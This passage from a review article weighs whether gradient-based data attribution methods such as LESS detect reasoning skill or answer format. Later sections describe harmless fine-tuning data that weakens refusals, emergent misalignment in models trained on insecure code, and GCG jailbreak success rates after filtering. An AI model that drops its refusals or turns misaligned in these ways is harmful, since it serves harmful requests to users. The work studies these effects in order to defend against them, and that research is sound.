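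They then removed training texts for 50 queries that the model could answer and fine-tuned it again. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on those queries by 34%. Removing the texts ranked highest by BM25, or even those that the benchmark lists as stating the facts, lowered it by less than half as much. The model could evidently answer many of the questions without the texts that stated the answers, perhaps because it had learned the facts in pretraining or could infer them from other texts. A method could therefore pass the retrieval test by finding every text that stated a fact, yet miss much of the data that the model's answers depended on.

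## What gradient similarity detects in language models

When a training example's gradient resembles a target's, the two may require the same reasoning, or their answers may only have the same form. Xia and colleagues believe that LESS, their method for choosing fine-tuning data, finds examples that require the same reasoning skills as the target task. Other researchers have found that gradient similarity mostly reflects surface form, such as whether the answer is a single letter or a long explanation. The difference matters because a reasoning skill should still help when the question is asked in another way, while practice with a format may only help on tests that use it.

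### The case for skills

Xia and colleagues support their interpretation by comparing the examples that different methods select. For a Bengali question from TydiQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark, word overlap and hidden-state similarity returned Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as hate-speech detection, while LESS returned an English question about a supplied passage. For a maths question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, LESS selected a maths problem of similar difficulty, while hidden-state similarity selected a question that required no mathematical reasoning.

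The Bengali example shows that LESS can match examples across languages, but it may still be matching them by answer format, because questions about a passage tend to have similar answers in any language. Xia and colleagues themselves attribute the selections partly to format. For MMLU, LESS mostly chose examples from FLAN V2, which they find intuitive because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. For BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it mostly chose from a collection of worked solutions, and the BBH examples also contain step-by-step reasoning.

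The lengths of the selected answers are consistent with either interpretation. They averaged 15 tokens for MMLU, where the expected answer is a letter, 44 for TydiQA, where it is a short phrase, and 101 for BBH, where it is a written-out solution. Randomly selected answers averaged 105 tokens.

### Format at the start of fine-tuning

In an earlier paper, *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) directly measured how format affects gradients. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". After 300 steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False".

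One experiment used shuffled labels to isolate the part of the gradient that teaches format. Training on the shuffled data could still teach the model to answer "True" or "False", but not when each answer was correct. The cosine similarity between the gradients on the shuffled and original data was about 1 at the start of fine-tuning and about 0.2 after 400 steps.

A calculation for the last layer shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.02 and the word "The" the remaining 0.92. Two questions with the correct answers A and B then have error vectors with a cosine of 0.45, mainly because a training step on either one makes "The" less likely. Once the model has learned to answer with a letter and gives each one a probability of 0.25, the cosine falls to −0.33, because the steps no longer share the effect of lowering "The" and each makes the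 other question's answer less likely.

Wang and colleagues compared whole batches from a single dataset, however. Attribution and data selection compare individual examples, usually from different datasets.

### Varying task and format separately

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, made the comparison between datasets. At KAIST, a South Korean university, they took five benchmarks that test trivia, reading comprehension, school maths, science and predicting the output of code. They rewrote the questions from each benchmark in seven answer formats, which form three classes:

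- two binary formats, True/False and Yes/No
- four multiple-choice formats, with options labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- JSON, a structured text format in which the model writes out the answer itself.

This gave 35 datasets, any two of which share a task, a format or neither. For 64 examples from each, Kim and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer and compressed it to 16,384 numbers with CountSketch. They left out the word-embedding and output matrices to keep shared answer words from raising the similarity.

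For each pair of datasets, Kim and colleagues averaged the cosine over all 4,096 pairs of examples. These averages aren't directly comparable, because gradients vary more within some datasets than within others. They therefore assume that each normalized gradient is the sum of a direction common to its dataset and independent noise. If c_A and c_B are the average cosines between different examples within datasets A and B, the measured average is the cosine between the two common directions multiplied by √(c_A c_B). Dividing by this factor corrects for the noise. For example, if c_A is 0.2 and c_B is 0.05, the factor is 0.1, and a measured average of 0.04 becomes 0.4.

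| Pairs of datasets | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Different tasks, same class of format | about 0.4 |
| Same task, different classes of format | about 0 |
| Different tasks, different classes of format | −0.001 |

The first two rows summarize eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In these models, science questions with lettered options had more in common with maths questions with lettered options than with the same science questions in True/False form. The same pattern appeared at ten pretraining checkpoints each of OLMo and Pythia, and after each later stage of OLMo's training.

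### Dataset averages and individual questions

The correction compares the average gradient directions of whole datasets and treats everything that varies between questions, including their subject, as noise. The near-zero result therefore shows that a shared task doesn't align the datasets' average gradients, but individual gradients could still carry information about content.

If all versions of a benchmark use the same 64 questions, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs compare a question with itself in another format. Suppose these pairs had a cosine of 0.1 and all the others zero. The average would be about 0.0016, and dividing by a factor of 0.1 would give 0.016. Kim and colleagues treat values within 0.02 of zero as showing no alignment, so they would miss this effect. Averaging the matching and non-matching pairs separately would reveal it.

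There is good evidence that gradients can identify content when the format varies less. In the retrieval test by Hinterleitner and colleagues, for example, the full gradient almost always matched a paraphrased example to its original. Format may determine which large group of examples scores highly, while content affects the ranking within that group. Kim and colleagues' two main comparisons don't test this, because neither measures whether a shared task increases similarity between examples in the same format.

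Reasoning is also unlikely to show up in the gradient with the chosen formats, because none of the seven includes written-out reasoning. A True/False or multiple-choice answer is only a word or a label. A skill might be easier to detect in the gradient of a full solution.

### What LESS selected

Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS had chosen. Xia and colleagues had released its selections for three benchmarks, each of 13,533 examples from its candidate pool. Kim and colleagues sorted the examples by answer format with a set of rules, which agreed with human labels on 27 of 30 examples. They then divided each format's share of a selection by its share of the pool.

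| Target | Target's own format | Share relative to the pool | Approximate share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 1.9 times | 48% |

The last column multiplies the ratio by the format's share of the pool. Letter answers make up only 0.9% of the pool, so although LESS selected them at 3.7 times that rate for MMLU, about 97% of the MMLU selection has some other format. Long answers make up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the MMLU selection, so LESS seems to have favoured brief answers rather than option letters specifically.

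The BBH figures depend heavily on how the data is labelled. Under the rules, only 6% of the examples in the collection of worked solutions counted as chain of thought. When Kim and colleagues labelled the whole collection as chain of thought, the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.7. But chain of thought then made up about 38% of the pool and 64% of the selection, so the preference for it was much larger even though the ratio was smaller.

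These selections can't settle the dispute because skill and format vary together in the pool. A method that detected reasoning would select many worked solutions, and so would a method that detected their layout.

### Answer length and scores across tasks

The form of the target's answers can also affect how many examples a method selects for each task. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used LESS to choose data for seven benchmarks at once. Each benchmark supplied the same number of target examples, but MMLU received the highest average scores, even though the training pool consisted mainly of maths, coding and logic problems. LESS therefore chose many examples for MMLU, but with 10% of the data, the model scored 64.7 on that benchmark, compared with 64.9 for random data.

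MMLU also has the shortest answers. Across six of the benchmarks, average score and answer length had a correlation of −0.769. This excludes IFEval, an instruction-following test that didn't fit the pattern, and with only six points, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Across individual target examples, the correlation was only −0.083, so Dai and colleagues describe length as a partial explanation. Because LESS already uses cosines, which ignore magnitude, they suggest that averaging over an answer's tokens may bias the gradient's direction as well as its magnitude.

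Such differences matter only when a method compares scores across targets. If every training example scores 0.01 higher for MMLU than for BBH, the ranking for each benchmark stays the same, but a combined ranking favours examples that suit MMLU. Dai and colleagues therefore put the scores for each target example on a common scale. They also choose training examples one at a time, favouring the targets least well served by the examples already chosen. With 10% of the data, their method averaged 46.0 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 44.4 for LESS and 44.9 for random selection.

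### Harmless examples that weaken safety

A model's behaviour may sometimes change because of the form of the answers it is trained on. Fine-tuning can make a language model more willing to answer harmful requests even if the training data contains nothing harmful. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, for the examples responsible.

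They computed normalized gradients over the first ten tokens of each response and scored a training example z by

g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe,

where g_harm is the average gradient of ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. The subtraction cancels much of what the two sets have in common, including the topics of the requests, and leaves mainly the difference between complying and refusing.

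Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the 100 top-scoring Alpaca examples made it comply with 66.5% of harmful test requests, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples. For Dolly, the figures were 53.3% and 8.2%. Choosing examples by hidden states instead of gradients worked slightly better on Alpaca, at 71.0%, but worse on Dolly, at 31.8%. Without the subtraction, the gradient ranking failed, and the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did more damage than the 100 highest-scoring ones.

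Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions, and training on them weakened the model's refusals. Their format suggests that gradient similarity detected surface form, which is especially prominent in the first few tokens, the only ones He and colleagues considered. These examples plausibly weaken refusals by teaching the model to start answering immediately, which is the opposite of how a refusal begins. Random maths examples also did more harm than random examples from varied instruction datasets.

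### Tracing harmful behaviour to insecure code

The strongest evidence that gradients can connect texts of different forms comes from emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of such answers from two of these models with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. The two sets of code were closely matched in form, and the harmful answers were ordinary text.

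They measured the AUC, in this case the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

| Model used for the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 |

Answer format can't easily explain the result for Mistral. However, the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Training changes an example's gradient, so the scores may partly reflect whether a model had trained on the code. The results before fine-tuning don't rule this out, because the models had not yet been fine-tuned on either set. Repeating the comparison with a model fine-tuned on the secure examples would be a better control.

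When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so the secure examples usually scored higher than the insecure ones. Mistral still reached 0.832 with Qwen's answers. The Qwen result is another reason for caution, because changing the source of the harmful answers shouldn't reverse the ranking if gradients simply measured how harmful an example's influence was.

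### Removing the data that gradients flag

Reddy and colleagues then applied gradient similarity to Tulu 3, a large collection of fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to a set of unsafe answers and trained several models on the rest. They then attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

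| Training data | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by the method of He and colleagues | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| 20% removed by gradient similarity | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

Gradient similarity gave the lowest rate for every model, while scores on general, maths, coding and medical tests mostly stayed close to those from the full dataset. The gradients came from a separate Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the flagged examples evidently affected other models too. This is good evidence that the flagged examples as a group influence safety, but it doesn't show which of their properties is responsible.

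Reddy and colleagues argue that the gradients respond to more than surface content. Their filter removed between 7.9% and 19.4% of each of three maths collections, while the language-model judge removed 15.4% to 15.6%. However, the judge gave every example a whole-number score from 0 to 5, and a random draw broke ties at the cutoff. If nearly all the maths examples had the same score, the draw would have removed about the same share of each collection. The judge's even rates are therefore a poor baseline for surface similarity.

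Several patterns in the removed data involve the form of the examples. Examples with Python error messages were removed 1.7 times as often as average in one maths collection, as were simple requests to write a Python function in another collection. Length alone doesn't explain the removals, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven main subsets. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but they call these patterns suggestive rather than established.

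The filter also removed about 40% of two collections of safety data, twice the overall rate. In one case, it discarded a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Training on a refusal teaches a model not to comply, so the similarity probably came from the topic of the request. The gradient methods that Jiao and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake when they ranked safe replies to toxic prompts among the unsafe examples.

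### Replies to the format result

A match in format can be useful. If a training step on one multiple-choice question makes a model better at answering other questions with a letter, a high gradient score correctly predicts the benefit. Kim and colleagues accept that data with a matching format often improves benchmark results, but they dispute that the improvement shows a shared skill. They also warn that data selection may work less well when format and task don't coincide.

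The result also covers a narrow range of data. All five benchmarks contain English questions with definite answers, and JSON is the only format in its class. Kim and colleagues chose the formats and classes themselves, so other groupings might give different results.

LESS also uses warmup training, which Kim and colleagues do not describe. This could matter, because in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, format dominated the gradient much less after 400 steps of fine-tuning. The main format experiment may therefore overstate how much format affects LESS's scores, although the released selections do reflect the warmup.

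Studies of pretraining data have reported more abstract connections between influential documents and a model's output. Kim and colleagues reply that these studies examine how pretraining documents influence generated text, rather than similarity between fine-tuning examples. The studies also used influence functions, which correct for curvature. TrackStar also corrects for curvature, but Kim and colleagues note that word-overlap methods remain competitive with it at tracing facts.

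Correcting for curvature could change how much shared format and shared skill contribute to gradient similarity. Suppose a multiple-choice maths question has a gradient component of 2 along a format direction and 1 along a maths direction. Its dot product with a multiple-choice history question that has the same format component is 4, and with a maths question in another format that has the same maths component it is 1. If half the training examples are multiple-choice and a tenth are maths questions, the average squared components are 2 for format and 0.1 for maths. Dividing each dot product by the average for the shared direction, and ignoring interactions between the directions, gives 2 for the history question and 10 for the maths question. Kim and colleagues measured plain cosines, so their results don't show whether a curvature correction would have this effect on real models.

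### How to separate format from skill

Kim and colleagues propose giving all the examples in a pool the same answer format, then checking whether selection depends more on content and whether fine-tuning works better. A more direct test would use a pool for which the two readings predict different selections. If the target were multiple-choice maths, for example, the pool could contain maths questions in other formats and multiple-choice questions on other subjects. It should contain no multiple-choice maths, because both readings predict that a gradient method would choose it.

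Researchers could then train one model on the examples LESS selects and another on random examples with the same mix of formats. They could test both on new maths questions, in multiple-choice form and in a format absent from both training sets. If gradients detect mathematical skill, LESS should choose mostly maths questions, and its model should do better in both tests. If they mainly detect format, LESS should choose multiple-choice questions on any subject, and its model should have little or no advantage. Repeating the selection with a normalized, curvature-corrected score would show whether the answer depends on plain gradient similarity.

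A simpler test could be to train Llama 2 on random examples from the existing LESS pool that match the LESS selection in format and answer length. Llama 2 scored 50.2 on MMLU after training on the LESS selection and 46.5 after training on random data. The test would show how much of that 3.7-point gain comes from format and length alone.
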